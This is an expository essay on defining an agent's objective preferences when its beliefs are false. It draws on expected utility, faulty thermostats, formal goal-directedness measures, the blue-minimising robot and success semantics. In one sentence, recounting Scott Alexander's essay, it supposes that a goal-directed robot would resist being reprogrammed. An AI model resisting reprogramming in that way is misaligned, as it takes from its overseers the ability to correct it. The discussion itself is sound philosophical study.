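# Defining an agent's objective preferences when its beliefs may be false

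## Wanting one thing and choosing another: the background

An agent's choices depend on what it wants and what it believes, so false beliefs can lead it to choose against its own wants. Its objective preferences are, roughly, the preferences an observer could attribute to it after correcting for those false beliefs. The subject belongs partly to decision theory, the study of how beliefs and desires combine in choice, and partly to the philosophy of welfare, the study of what makes a life go well for the person living it. An agent here is usually a person, but it can be anything that chooses, or that behaves enough like a chooser for the word "prefers" to be useful.

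Suppose a driver is going home after a week of rain and can take either a valley road or a hill road. She takes the valley road because it is usually quicker, but the river has flooded it and she has to drive back to the fork. She chose the valley road, and would have said she preferred it if asked. But she wanted to be home soon, and the hill road would have got her there sooner. Most people would happily say both that she preferred the valley road and that she really wanted the hill road. It is difficult to say exactly what makes the second claim true in a way that still gives sensible answers when the agent is confused about more than whether a road is flooded.

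One way to avoid the problem is to identify preference with choice, as many economists do. If the driver took the valley road, she preferred it, and there is nothing more to find out. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, defends this reading for decision theory but concedes that the options must be described in a way that fits what the agent believes about them. Otherwise the driver will look inconsistent when she hears about the flood and goes over the hill the next evening, although she has only learned something. So even when an economist reads her preference off her choice, it is a preference for "the quick way home", which already involves her beliefs.

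### Acts, states and outcomes

Decision theorists break a choice like the driver's into acts, states and outcomes. The acts are the options open to her, which are taking the valley road or taking the hill road. The states are the possible conditions outside her control that determine where each act leads. Here, the valley road is either open or under water. An outcome is what she gets from a given act in a given state. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* stresses that an outcome must include everything that matters to the agent, so if she minds the petrol or the bends on the hill, the outcome includes those too. The division comes from the statistician Leonard Savage's work of 1954. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes Savage's outcomes as the target of desire and his states as the target of belief.

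Both attitudes come in degrees. The driver's credence in a state is how probable she takes it to be, as a number from 0 to 1, and her credences across all the states must add up to 1. Her utility function gives each outcome a number that represents how strongly she prefers it to the others. Nothing here requires her to be selfish: she may want to be home for somebody else's sake. Suppose she is fairly confident that the valley road is open, and that her credences and utilities (in brackets) are these:

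| | Valley road open (0.9) | Valley road under water (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the valley road | home in 15 minutes (10) | home in 75 minutes (0) |
| Take the hill road | home in 30 minutes (7) | home in 30 minutes (7) |

The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities it might lead to, with the probabilities of the states as weights:

EU(a) = sum over states s of P(s) × U(outcome of a in s)

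For the valley road this comes to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. For the hill road it is 7 whatever the river does. The standard theory is that a rational agent picks the act with the highest expected utility, so she goes by the valley. (The word "expected" is a little misleading. She does not expect to get 9 of anything, since the valley road will give her either 10 or 0.)

The utility numbers have no natural zero or unit, so adding five to all of them, or doubling them all, leaves every comparison between acts unchanged. The relative sizes of the gaps between them do matter. If the driver cared so little about an extra fifteen minutes that she put the hill road at 9.5, she would still rank the three outcomes in the same order, but with the same credences she would now go over the hill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* has a similar example about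 whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. If a dry walk with free hands is worth 10, a dry walk with the umbrella 5 and getting wet 0, taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 5 to 4. If the values are instead 8, 4 and 2, the ranking of outcomes is the same, but leaving the umbrella at home has the higher expected utility, 4.4 to 4. An account of what an agent really prefers therefore has to supply more than a ranking of outcomes, at least if it is to be applied to choices under uncertainty.

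### Preferences over acts and preferences over outcomes

An agent's subjective preference is the ranking of acts that follows from its utilities and its own credences, so it can change when the credences change. In the driver's case, the valley road's expected utility is ten times her credence that it is open, so she prefers it to the hill road only while that credence is above 0.7. If a neighbour rings to mention the river and her credence drops to 0.5, her preference between the roads reverses, even though what she wants has not changed.

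*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a forager who finds a mushroom that is either an edible paddy straw or a deadly death cap. Her utilities are +1 for a good meal, −1 for staying hungry and −100 for dying. If her credence that it is a paddy straw is 0.8, eating it has an expected utility of −19.2, so it is sensible to go hungry. At a credence of 0.99, eating it has an expected utility of −0.01, which is better than −1. If she then eats it and it is a death cap, she has applied the formula correctly but gets the outcome she ranks far below the others.

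Preferences among outcomes need not shift with a person's beliefs if the outcomes are described fully enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) points out that someone's wish to win a trip to Florida depends on what she believes about the weather there. But if the prize is split into "Florida in sunshine" and "Florida in a hurricane", she can rank the two without knowing which she would get. Thoma illustrates how detailed the descriptions may have to be. In decision theory, the object of a preference is less like "that I drink some coffee" and more like coffee in the morning, on a day when I am not late, with enough left for my flatmate.

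Decision theorists have built this stability into their models. One of Savage's axioms is that learning which state is actual does not change the ranking of outcomes. Richard Jeffrey's 1977 model has the same feature at the level of whole possible worlds. There, the utility of a proposition is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of the worlds in which it is true. New information changes the weights, and with them the agent's preferences among propositions, but not the utilities of the worlds.

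This assumption about agents may not hold for real people, however. The encyclopedia's entry on preferences collects evidence that tastes themselves change with age, hormones, habit and other factors. A person who learns a great deal may also come to care about different things, not just find better ways to get what they already wanted. Several of the later disputes depend on whether this can happen.

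The same contrast appears in ordinary talk as the difference between intrinsic desire, which is wanting something for its own sake, and instrumental desire, which is wanting it as a means to something else. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, works through the case of a sister with pneumonia, who has a 0.9 chance of living if she gets penicillin and a 0.3 chance if she does not. If her living has a utility of 1 and her dying has a utility of 0, giving her the drug has an expected utility of 0.9 and withholding it has one of 0.3. But if her brother believes that penicillin causes pneumonia, he will fight to keep it away from her out of the same wish to save her life. With the utility function fixed, what he wants as a means depends entirely on what he believes about the facts.

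The difference between ends and means is easy to miss in English, because "I want to save my sister" and "I want to give her penicillin" use the same verb. It is also hard to tell in practice where a chain of means stops. In the essay's example, a person wants to ban guns to reduce crime. Reducing crime sounds like an end, but the person probably wants it for the sake of human lives and happiness. Anyone who proposes to correct an agent's beliefs and keep its ends must first find out which of its wants are ends.

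On a view that goes back to David Hume, we can rationally criticize a desire only if it is instrumental or conflicts with other desires. The encyclopedia's entry adds that criticizing an instrumental desire may really be criticizing the false belief behind it. Some philosophers disagree and think we can rationally criticize intrinsic desires too. If Hume's followers are right, though, nothing is wrong with the driver's desires. She wants to take the valley road only because she wants to get home and is mistaken about the river.

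### What "objective" means here

"Objective preference" is not a standard term, and some philosophers will find it nearly contradictory. The entry on preferences defines a preference as an agent's *subjective* comparative evaluation and distinguishes it from the claim that one thing is impersonally better than another.

The word "objective" is ambiguous, however. It can mean that an answer does not depend on the agent's errors. For example, the hill road would have got the driver home sooner whatever she thought about the river. It can also mean that an answer does not depend on the agent's attitudes at all, so that getting home soon would be better even if she did not care about it. Objective preference requires only independence from error. The hill road was the right one for the driver because she wanted to be home, but the valley road would have been right if she had gone out to photograph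 the flood.

These two kinds of objectivity enter the expected-utility formula separately, one through P and the other through U. P usually stands for the agent's credences, but according to the encyclopedia's entry on expected utility, it can equally stand for objective chances or for the degrees of belief that the evidence warrants. U usually stands for the agent's own preferences, though the philosopher John Broome reads it as a measure of objective betterness. We can therefore correct P and still base U on the agent's own preferences.

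The closest published terms are "true preferences", "objective interests" and "volition". The economist John Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, uses "true preferences" for what a person would prefer if he had all the relevant information and made full use of it. The philosopher Peter Railton uses "objective interests" for the facts about a person, including his tastes, that would lead a fully informed version of him to want him to want something. Eliezer Yudkowsky uses "volition" in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), a proposal about what a very powerful AI should aim at. If someone picks box A because he guesses that it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, then he wants box B in the sense Yudkowsky calls "volition".

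### Three kinds of definition and three questions

Definitions of objective preference fall into three families. The first takes an outside view and defines an agent's preferences as the states of the world that its behaviour reliably brings about. The second defines them as what the agent would want without its ignorance and factual errors. The third keeps the agent's utilities as they are and recomputes expected utility with better probabilities.

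All three give the same result for the driver. Someone who watched her for a year would see her reach home nearly every evening, by whichever road was open, and would be unlikely to conclude that she preferred flooded roads. If she had known about the river, she would have taken the hill road. If we replace her credence of 0.9 with the true value of 0, the valley road scores 0 and the hill road scores 7.

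The three approaches agree partly by luck, because they have different requirements. Judging by success requires no information about the agent's beliefs, which makes it attractive for simple systems, but it does require observing the agent in a fair range of situations, and a verdict based on a single failed trip would be worthless. Idealising the agent allows new information to change its desires as well as its plans. Recomputing expected utility holds desires fixed by stipulation, but it requires a standard for which probabilities count as better. If a careful reading of the weather report supports a probability of 0.8 that the road is open, the valley has the higher expected utility, 8 to 7, and the driver's only mistake was about the river itself.

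These definitions also do not all answer the same question. What an agent wants, what is good for it and what it ought to do are different and easily confused. A parent may prefer to die rather than let a child die. That preference does not depend on a false belief, and fuller information would not change it, but dying is not obviously good for the parent. A burglar who takes the wrong road to the house he means to rob wants, in the corrected sense, to be on the other road, but it hardly follows that he ought to be.

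"Ought" is also ambiguous between what an agent should do given all the facts and what it should do given its information. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a doctor who recommends a smallpox vaccine for an infant, knowing that it kills about one child in a million, and the infant dies. The advice was wrong given how things turned out, but right given what the doctor knew.

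The writers who use the nearest terms were asking different questions. Harsanyi mentions a person's true preferences and true interests in the same phrase, and wants to use the corrected preferences in welfare economics and ethics. Railton uses objective interests to explain what is good for someone. Yudkowsky's example is about what would count as helping the person who asked for the wrong box. Of the three questions, only the question of what it "wants" applies well to a thermostat, since it is hard to see what could be good for a thermostat or what duties it could have.

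## A thermostat with a faulty sensor: judging a system by what it achieves

Someone sets a living room thermostat to 20 degrees. Its sensor reads 3 degrees too high, so it shuts the heating off at 17 degrees, and the room stays at about 17 all winter. An observer who saw only a log of the room temperature would conclude that the thermostat preferred 17. The person who set the dial would say that it was trying to reach 20 and failing. A thermostat is very simple and nobody can ask it what it prefers, so it is a good test of the outside view, on which a system's preferences are the states it reliably brings about.

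### Three ways to predict a thermostat

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) is about systems whose behaviour people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. We treat the system as a rational agent and work out what it would do, given what it believes and wants. In the physical stance, we instead predict from the system's materials and the laws of physics, and in the design stance, we predict from its purpose and ignore how it works. The computer scientist John McCarthy explains all three in *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983). Most people use the design stance with an alarm clock, because they can tell when it will ring without knowing whether it contains springs or chips. Someone repairing a broken clock has to use the physical stance.

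An engineer who measured the faulty sensor could use the physical stance to predict that the room will settle at 17 degrees. The design stance wrongly predicts 20 because it assumes that the machine works as its designer intended, but it does explain why we call the thermostat faulty instead of calling it a thermostat for 17-degree rooms. Using the intentional stance, we can say that the thermostat wants the room at 20 and believes that the room is already at 20. That gives the right prediction, but so does saying that it wants the room at 17 and knows that the room is at 17.

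### Ascribing beliefs to a thermostat

McCarthy argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that we can legitimately ascribe beliefs to thermostats. He admits that we can understand how a thermostat works without doing so, but he chooses it because a simple case makes clear what the ascription involves. His basic thermostat has three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room be OK. It has no other beliefs, not even about whether the heating is on. To allow for errors in the thermometer, he suggests ascribing beliefs about the actual temperature.

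McCarthy gives criteria for judging a whole scheme of ascribed beliefs and goals, rather than a direct test for whether a machine has a given belief. The beliefs should be fairly consistent and should change sensibly as information comes in, and the machine should mostly do what it believes will achieve its goals. We should ascribe as few beliefs as we can and prefer a scheme that covers a family of machines to one that covers a single machine. A good scheme also matches our ideas of what the machine would believe, but McCarthy says explicitly that these beliefs may be false.

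The criterion about families of machines is probably the best reason in his paper for thinking that the faulty thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees. "It wants the temperature on the dial and believes its sensor" fits every thermostat of that model, including the broken ones, while "it wants 3 degrees less than the dial setting and knows the true temperature" fits only this one. But the criterion does not fully settle that the thermostat wants the room at 20, because "it wants its sensor reading to match the dial" also fits every thermostat of that model.

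McCarthy also gives an example from his own house of why it can be useful to consider false beliefs. It was too hot upstairs, and the question was whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there or the furnace's thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken. The downstairs controller had tried to turn off the hot water, but a valve had stuck. An observer with only a temperature log could not have told these explanations apart, and might have concluded that the system preferred a hot upstairs.

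### Scoring a system by its success

To make the outside view precise, we need to measure how well a system does by a given goal. Let a policy be the rule by which the system turns its inputs into actions, and let the environment be everything else that determines where those actions lead. The success score is the expected utility that the policy earns in the environment, according to some candidate utility function U:

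Score(policy, environment, U) = sum over outcomes o of P(o | policy, environment) × U(o)

This is the formula for the driver's expected utility, except that P now stands for the real probabilities instead of the agent's credences, so the system's beliefs do not appear in it. Under the naive external definition of preference, a system prefers whatever it is best at bringing about, so we attribute to it the utility function with the highest score.

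The candidates have to share a scale, or we could make any of them win by adding a large number to its utilities. For the thermostat, each candidate is a target temperature, and it loses one unit of utility for each degree between the room's temperature and the target. In a room at 17 degrees, "prefers 17" scores 0, the maximum, and "prefers 20" scores −3. So on the naive definition the thermostat prefers 17 and is working perfectly. But any thermostat would count as working perfectly, because whatever temperature a room settles at, some candidate has that temperature as its target. A system that we observe in only one environment can therefore never count as mistaken.

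The natural remedy is to observe it in several environments. Suppose there are three, with sensor errors of 0, +3 and −3 degrees. The thermostat still heats until its reading is 20, so the room settles at 20, 17 and 23, and the candidates miss by these amounts:

| Sensor error | Room settles at | "Prefers 20" | "Prefers 17" | "Prefers a reading of 20" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
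| +3 | 17 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| −3 | 23 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Average | | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Varying the environment has exposed the thermostat's false belief. The thermostat reaches 17 only when its sensor misleads it in one particular way, so "prefers 20" now fits what it achieves better than "prefers 17" does.

The sensor is arguably part of the thermostat, which would make these three different thermostats rather than one thermostat in three environments. McCarthy's 1983 article gives an example that avoids this problem. The instructions for an electric blanket warned that if the owner put the control on a radiator, it would "think" the entire room was hot and make the bed too cold. It would make the bed too hot if the owner put it on a cold window sill. The control works correctly, and the error comes entirely from where the owner puts it, so the same hardware can have an error of +3 one night and −3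 the next.

A more serious problem is that the result depends on which environments we count and how much weight we give them. With this scoring, "prefers 17" beats "prefers 20" whenever the environments with an error of +3 have more than half the total weight. If the three errors had been 0, +3 and +3, "prefers 17" would have missed by 1 on average and "prefers 20" by 2. (In general, scoring by distance picks out the median of the temperatures that the room settles at.) "Prefers 20" came out ahead because the errors were balanced around zero. Treating an accurate sensor as the normal case and placing the faults evenly on either side of it seems natural because we already know what a thermostat is for, and that knowledge comes from the design stance, not the success score.

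The last column of the table shows a different difficulty. The thermostat always achieves a reading of 20, and would do so in any other environment where the heating was strong enough, so it is hard to see how success alone could ever count against "prefers a reading of 20". A system acts on its inputs, so a misleading input makes it miss goals about the world but not goals about the input itself. Including more kinds of error therefore increases the advantage of goals about inputs.

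The same thing happens with people. Suppose a woman means to reach her office at nine every day, but her watch is wrong by a different amount each week. She arrives at different times, but always when her watch shows nine, so "wants her watch to show nine when she arrives" gets a higher success score than "wants to be on time". We canSee that this is the wrong description because she could make her watch show nine by winding it back, and she does not. We cannot run the same test on an ordinary thermostat, because it can only switch the heating on and off and has no way to change its reading directly. Ruling out goals about readings by stipulation would assume that the thermostat's preferences are about the room, which the definition was supposed to settle.

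### Formal measures of goal-directedness

The success score also favours goals that are too easy. A preference for the room to be between 0 and 40 degrees, for example, is always satisfied too. Several researchers who have tried to formalise Dennett's intentional stance have dealt with this by judging a goal by how well it predicts what the system does, which is closer to what Dennett had in mind.

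Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of describing the same system. A "device" is a rule that maps inputs to outputs. An "agent" is a goal, together with the assumption that the system usually takes the best action for that goal. They give the two descriptions equal odds at the start and apply Bayes' rule to the observed behaviour:

P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

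M_agent is the probability of the behaviour averaged over all candidate goals, and M_device is its probability averaged over all candidate rules. An agent with a given goal takes one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, and M_agent is also averaged over the possible values of ε.

This was tested on a triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, "agent" was about 900 times as probable as "device". When it ran in circles for 25 steps, "device" was more probable by a factor of over 200 million. In another run, it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough. "Agent" was still much more probable, because the blue balloon was hard to reach and a simple reactive rule would have been unlikely to get there.

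In the general theory of Orseau and colleagues, the attributed beliefs can be false, because the agent can have an imperfect model of its environment and learn as it goes. But in the experiments they calculate the best actions from the real grid, so the 30 wasted steps on the way to the blue balloon count as random slips. Suppose the triangle had been following an old map on which a wall blocked the shorter route. Each step would have been sensible given the map, but the calculation would still count them as slips.

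Following Dennett, they describe the thermostat as being on the "knife edge" between device and agent, because "if the temperature is below the command, start heating" is about as simple as "make sure the temperature is close to the command". AlphaGo's policy network, which plays the board game go, also just reacts to the current position, but a mechanical description of it would be an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win at go" is very short. A faulty sensor arguably favours the device description of the thermostat. "Heat when the reading is below 20" is exactly right whatever the sensor error is, whereas an agent description requires us to choose 20 or 17 as the target temperature and add a belief to match.

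In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a graded measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a certain utility function than by guessing at random. In their main example, a mouse observes cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and runs one way or the other. The utility function gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

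A utility function does not predict anything until we assume something about how competent the mouse is. So they consider every level of expected utility that a mouse could achieve, and for each level they take the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible. For a single decision, the probability that such a policy takes action d in situation s is proportional to

exp(β × E[U | d, s])

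where E[U | d, s] is the expected utility of the action and β represents how reliably the mouse chooses the better one. If β is 0, the mouse is tossing a coin, and as β grows it goes to the cheese more and more often. MEG uses whichever β fits the mouse's behaviour best:

MEG = max over β of E[log(predicted probability of the action taken)] − log(1 / number of actions)

If the mouse runs towards the cheese 80% of the time, the first term is −0.50 and the second is −0.69, so its MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

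MEG avoids several of the success score's defects. Rescaling the utilities or adding a constant to them doesn't change it. A goal that the system cannot affect, or that every policy satisfies equally well, gets a MEG of zero, so "between 0 and 40 degrees" is no longer a serious candidate in a house whose temperature never leaves that range. MacDermott and colleagues also tested MEG in a small grid world where an agent has to reach a target while avoiding a cliff. As they enlarged the target area, the best policy's MEG for reaching it fell, which makes sense because doing well at an easy task is weaker evidence of aiming at it.

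However, MEG has no separate place for beliefs, and its formula calculates expected utilities from how the environment really works. A mouse that wants cheese but has a defective nose, so that it always smells the cheese on the wrong side, will run away from it. Its MEG for wanting cheese is 0.69, the same as for the perfect mouse, because β can be negative, so a policy that reliably minimises a utility function counts as just as goal-directed as one that maximises it. But its MEG for wanting to avoid cheese is also 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues mention that policies that do worse than chance could be given a minus sign, but that would break the tie in the wrong direction, giving the mouse 0.69 for avoiding cheese and −0.69 for wanting it.

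One of their theorems helps decide whether to describe the thermostat's goal in terms of the room's temperature or its own reading. Suppose that once we know some intermediate variable, the system's decision tells us nothing more about a later target. Then the system is at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate variable as towards the target. In their example, an agent with a goal for next week must also appear to have goals for tomorrow. The heating affects the thermostat's later readings only by warming the room. So as long as the sensor error is fixed, the thermostat is at least as goal-directed towards the room's temperature as towards its own reading, although the room temperature that best fits its behaviour is 17. If the error varies, the theorem no longer applies, because the error affects both the thermostat's decisions and its later readings.

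MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that much depends on which variables the observer considers as possible targets. For instance, any deterministic policy has the highest possible MEG towards its own actions, so the observer has to leave the actions out. They also point out that a goal may fit only because of the conditions in which we observed the system. They suggest that intervening on the system might separate true goals from spurious ones, but leave this to future work.

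Of these proposals, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, go furthest in allowing false beliefs. They start from a system's policy, a complete description of how it would respond to any sequence of inputs, and ask in which imaginary worlds that policy would be optimal. Each imaginary world, which they call a teleo-environment, takes the system's actions and returns sensor values, along with a signal of success or failure that the system cannot observe. If the policy is optimal in a teleo-environment, an observer may attribute to the system the beliefs and the goal that this teleo-environment represents. The attributed goal is to maximise the probability that success occurs at least once. The teleo-environment need not resemble the real world, which is not part of their framework.

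To apply this to the faulty thermostat, we can define success as the room passing an inspection at some unknown time. In one suitable teleo-environment, the sensor is accurate and the inspector requires 20 degrees. In another, the sensor reads 3 degrees too high and the inspector requires 17. In a third, the inspector looks only at the reading. Assuming the thermostat's rule is the best one available in each, all three attributions are permissible, and the framework provides no way to choose between them.

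The framework also permits much stranger interpretations. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), proves that every system has at least a trivial interpretation of this kind, and that every deterministic policy is the only optimal one in some teleo-environment. This is because we can imagine a world in which any departure from what the system actually does would make success impossible. On that reading, the thermostat believes that it can succeed only by clicking on and off exactly as it does. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such an attribution would ever be useful, and they regard their framework's lack of any ranking of interpretations as a limitation.

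Another obstacle to defining the thermostat's objective preferences is that a teleo-environment combines the goal and the believed world in a single object. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that the two cannot easily be separated, which makes it hard to keep the thermostat's goal, remove its false belief about the room and see what it would then do.

Even the attributed beliefs are not quite beliefs in the ordinary sense. In one of the paper's examples, an agent's first move either succeeds, with a probability of 0.9, and takes it to world X, or fails and takes it to world Y. The agent cannot tell which has happened. In X, action A would bring a second success, and in Y, action B would bring a first. Only one success counts, so the agent should always choose B. An observer who inferred the agent's beliefs from this choice might conclude that it was certain of being in Y. That belief would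 be false nine times out of ten, even though the agent has made no mistake. The paper's rule for updating attributed beliefs leads to this result because it assumes at each step that the agent has not succeeded yet. The paper mentions comparing the agent's attributed beliefs with the observer's own as a possible extension, and any account of objective preference along these lines would need that comparison.

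### The blue-minimising robot

Perhaps these measures struggle to find the thermostat's goal because it does not have one. Scott Alexander defends a similar view in *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, an essay on LessWrong. His robot moves forward and fires a laser at anything that appears blue enough in its camera image. Anyone watching would say that its goal was to destroy blue objects. But if we put it in a room with a grey projector that casts a blue hologram, it fires at the hologram and ignores the projector. If we fit its camera with a lens that inverts colours, it shoots at yellow things, and it does nothing to stop us fitting the lens. Adding a separate module with human-level intelligence, which understands what a hologram is, does not change this behaviour, because the program that fires the laser stays the same.

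We could try to save the goal by complicating it, saying that the robot's goal is to minimise whatever its current camera represents as blue, except for holograms. Alexander compares this to overfitting a curve. He thinks the robot is not maximising or minimising anything, and that if there was ever a goal, it belonged to the people who built the robot. Saying that the thermostat prefers a reading of 20 is a similar repair, though much less contrived.

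A commenter called Richard, who approaches the question from control theory, replied that Alexander was explaining the goal, not explaining it away. For Richard, a goal is the variable that a control system keeps near some reference value. The robot controls the number of blue objects, and its reference value is zero. If it meets blue objects that a laser cannot destroy, it is still a control system, but in an environment it cannot handle. Richard also gave the example of putting a candle next to a thermostat. The rest of the room gets colder, which would baffle anyone who did not know the thermostat was there. This is a good defence of the claim that thermostats have goals, but it seems to suggest that the goal concerns the sensor's reading rather than the room's temperature, because the temperature that stays constant is the one at the sensor.

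Alexander accepted that control theory describes the thermostat, but not that it describes the robot. He also wanted a stricter standard for goals. A robot that had the goal of killing terrorists would resist being reprogrammed to make cars, since that would leave more terrorists alive. When another commenter suggested that the blue robot's goal might be to *see* less blue, Alexander answered that it would then shoot its own camera once and stop. This is the same test as the one with the wristwatch, and here it counts against the idea that the robot's goal is about its inputs. The commenter replied that systems can have goals without pursuing them efficiently, as plenty of people do.

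In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett suggests a more moderate standard, on which talk of beliefs and wants is worthwhile when it unifies behaviour that a mechanical description would leave unconnected. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many stimuli, and its physiology probably would not show what those ways have in common. The blue robot and the thermostat each have only one way of doing things, so a mechanical description of either leaves out very little. If this standard is right, Alexander's scepticism is reasonable for both of them but does not extend to a hungry dog, still less to the driver who tries the hill road when she finds the valley flooded.

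Wei Dai, another commenter on *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, argued that the problem also arises for a robot that does have a goal. Suppose the robot plans its actions using a model of the world as a flat grid of cells with intrinsic colours, and always predicts that shooting a blue cell will change its colour. It assigns negative utility to blue cells, but the world contains no such cells, so it is unclear what the robot actually wants. One reply took the outside view to its conclusion and held that the robot's misconceptions are irrelevant, and that we should look only at whether its actions depend on how they would affect the actual future. If its misconceptions are bad enough, its actions may not depend on those effects, and we might then say that it is optimising a world other than ours.

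Another commenter doubted that we need to answer Wei Dai's question for the robot, since the robot doesn't care what it "actually wants". People do care, and we can ask them. If this commenter discovered that the world was very different from how it had seemed, they would offer some guesses and then defer to a smarter version of themselves.

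## A frog that snaps at pellets: what a preference is a preference for

A frog snaps at anything small and dark that moves past its eyes. In a pond, most such things are insects, so the frog gets fed. But if someone flicks small dark pellets past it, it snaps at those too. If the frog wants food, this is a mistake, and a frog that knew what pellets were would leave them alone. If it wants small, dark, moving things, it got what it wanted, and there is no false belief to correct.

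The thermostat raised a similar difficulty, because the success score could not show that it wanted a certain temperature and not just a certain reading. But unlike a thermostat, a frog gets hungry and then stops being hungry, and its ancestors survived by catching flies. Philosophers have used both kinds of fact to explain what mental states are about, which they call the states' content. Success semantics starts from the satisfaction of desires, and teleosemantics starts from the history that produced the states.

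### Success semantics

In 1927, the philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote about a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar. Avoiding them is useful to the chicken if they are poisonous, and not otherwise. Ramsey suggested that we could call this behaviour a belief that the caterpillars are poisonous, and that the belief is true if they are. Nanay (2012) notes in *Success semantics* that Ramsey explicitly left out beliefs that people express in words. J. T. Whyte dropped this restriction in 1990. Whyte's principle is that any belief's truth condition (the circumstances in which it is true) is whatever guarantees that actions based on it will satisfy the agent's desires.

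Suppose a thirsty hiker drinks from her flask. She will quench her thirst if there is water in it, so on Whyte's principle the belief that makes her drink is that there is water in the flask. *Still Unsuccessful* (González de Prado Salas, 2018) uses this example to show that true beliefs do not guarantee success, because the flask may have a hole that she has never thought about. Whyte's answer was that she also believes that nothing will get in her way. Nanay objects that she can drink without believing this, as long as she does not believe the opposite. If we define the extra belief as whatever guarantees success, the principle becomes true by definition.

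The hiker's success also depends on her other beliefs, such as her belief about how the cap comes off. The usual way to isolate one belief is to compare several actions that depend on it. González de Prado Salas tries this with the belief that the water in a pot is boiling. Someone who acts on it by cooking pasta will fail if the pasta is rotten. Rotten pasta doesn't matter to someone who uses the water to calibrate a thermometer to 100°C, but salt in the water will spoil the calibration. Comparing the two actions shows that the belief is not about pasta or salt. However, very low air pressure would spoil both, and no matter how many actions we compare, they may still have some obstacle in common. The problem is worst for animals that do only a few things with a given belief. A frog that has spotted something small and dark can do little except snap at it, so we have few other actions to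 compare.

Whyte's principle also requires us to know what the agent desires. If the frog desires food, its snap will succeed only if the thing in front of it is food, so its belief about the pellet is false. If it desires small, dark, moving things, it believes only that there is one in front of it, which is true. Both combinations explain the snap. We could similarly define a desire as being for whatever it would lead the agent to bring about if the agent's beliefs were true. But then we would need to know the agent's beliefs first, so the definitions would be circular.

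Whyte tried to break the circle in 1991 by finding basic desires whose objects we can identify without mentioning beliefs. On Chandler's (2006) reconstruction in *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions*, a desire is for an outcome if it causes an action that brings the outcome about, the outcome makes the desire go away, and this makes the desire more likely to cause the same action in future. Someone who wants chocolate goes to the fridge and eats some, which ends the craving and makes her more likely to go to the fridge the next time she craves chocolate. The last condition matters because a glass of sour milk can also end a desire for food, but nobody would want to drink it again.

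By this test, the frog probably wants food. If pellets leave it hungry, catching them does not end its desire, whereas catching enough flies does. But if the pellets filled its stomach, and it began to spend more time where they appeared, the test would count them as what it wanted. If its snapping were entirely innate and never changed with the results, nothing could pass the test.

The same problem arises for human desires. Shojaeenejad (2017), in *Success Semantics*, points out that imitation chocolate with the right taste, smell and crunch would end a craving for chocolate and reinforce the behaviour that led to it, so Whyte's test does not show that the craving was for real chocolate. Whyte's solution was to count an outcome only if it would still pass the test however much the agent's perception improved, since a keen enough palate could detect the fake. But a person with a much keener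 palate might also stop wanting ordinary chocolate, and then the test would identify her new desire instead of the one she has now.

Shojaeenejad instead accepts that the most basic desires are for experiences, such as a chocolate-like taste, and builds up from these to beliefs about the world and then to desires for real chocolate. That seems reasonable for chocolate, but it means a creature with only basic desires wants nothing outside itself. If the frog is such a creature, it wants a feeling of fullness, and filling pellets will satisfy that desire just as a false reading satisfies the thermostat.

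Chandler argues that we cannot build up from basic desires in any case. Suppose we know only that someone desires chocolate, and we want to work out the content of the belief that sends her to the fridge. Whyte's principle requires that belief, if true, to guarantee that *any* desire it might combine with is satisfied, including her desire to hide the chocolate from her children. So we need to know all those desires before we can identify the belief, although the belief was supposed to help us identify them. This is a strong objection to working in stages. We might be able to look instead for one assignment of beliefs and desires that fits everything at once, but we would then need a reason to think that only one assignment fits.

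### The passenger with two false beliefs

People can also succeed because of false beliefs. A passenger thinks that the 9:50 train leaves at 10:00, but his watch is ten minutes fast, so he reaches the platform in time to catch it. An observer who assumed that successful people have true beliefs would conclude that he knew when it left. Someone who tried to help him by correcting only one of his beliefs could make him worse off. If a friend had set his watch right and said nothing about the timetable, he would have missed the train.

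González de Prado Salas describes a similar passenger and reports a reply from Whyte and from Jérôme Dokic and Pascal Engel. They accept that a false belief can sometimes lead to success, but say that only a true belief would lead to success in all the actions that might follow from it. If the passenger tells a friend with an accurate watch to meet him on the train at ten, the friend will miss it. This seems right as long as one of the passenger's two errors can occur without the other. If he was wrong by ten minutes about every timetable, and he and everyone he dealt with used clocks that were ten minutes fast, they would never miss a train. But then it would be more natural to say that they used a different time zone than that they were always wrong.

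Simon Blackburn gives a different reply in his version of success semantics. He claims that truth is needed for non-accidental success, not that it guarantees success. When a person's thoughts about a thing lead to success, they typically do so because of some fact about that thing. But the passenger's thoughts about the departure time led to success only because of an unrelated fact about his watch.

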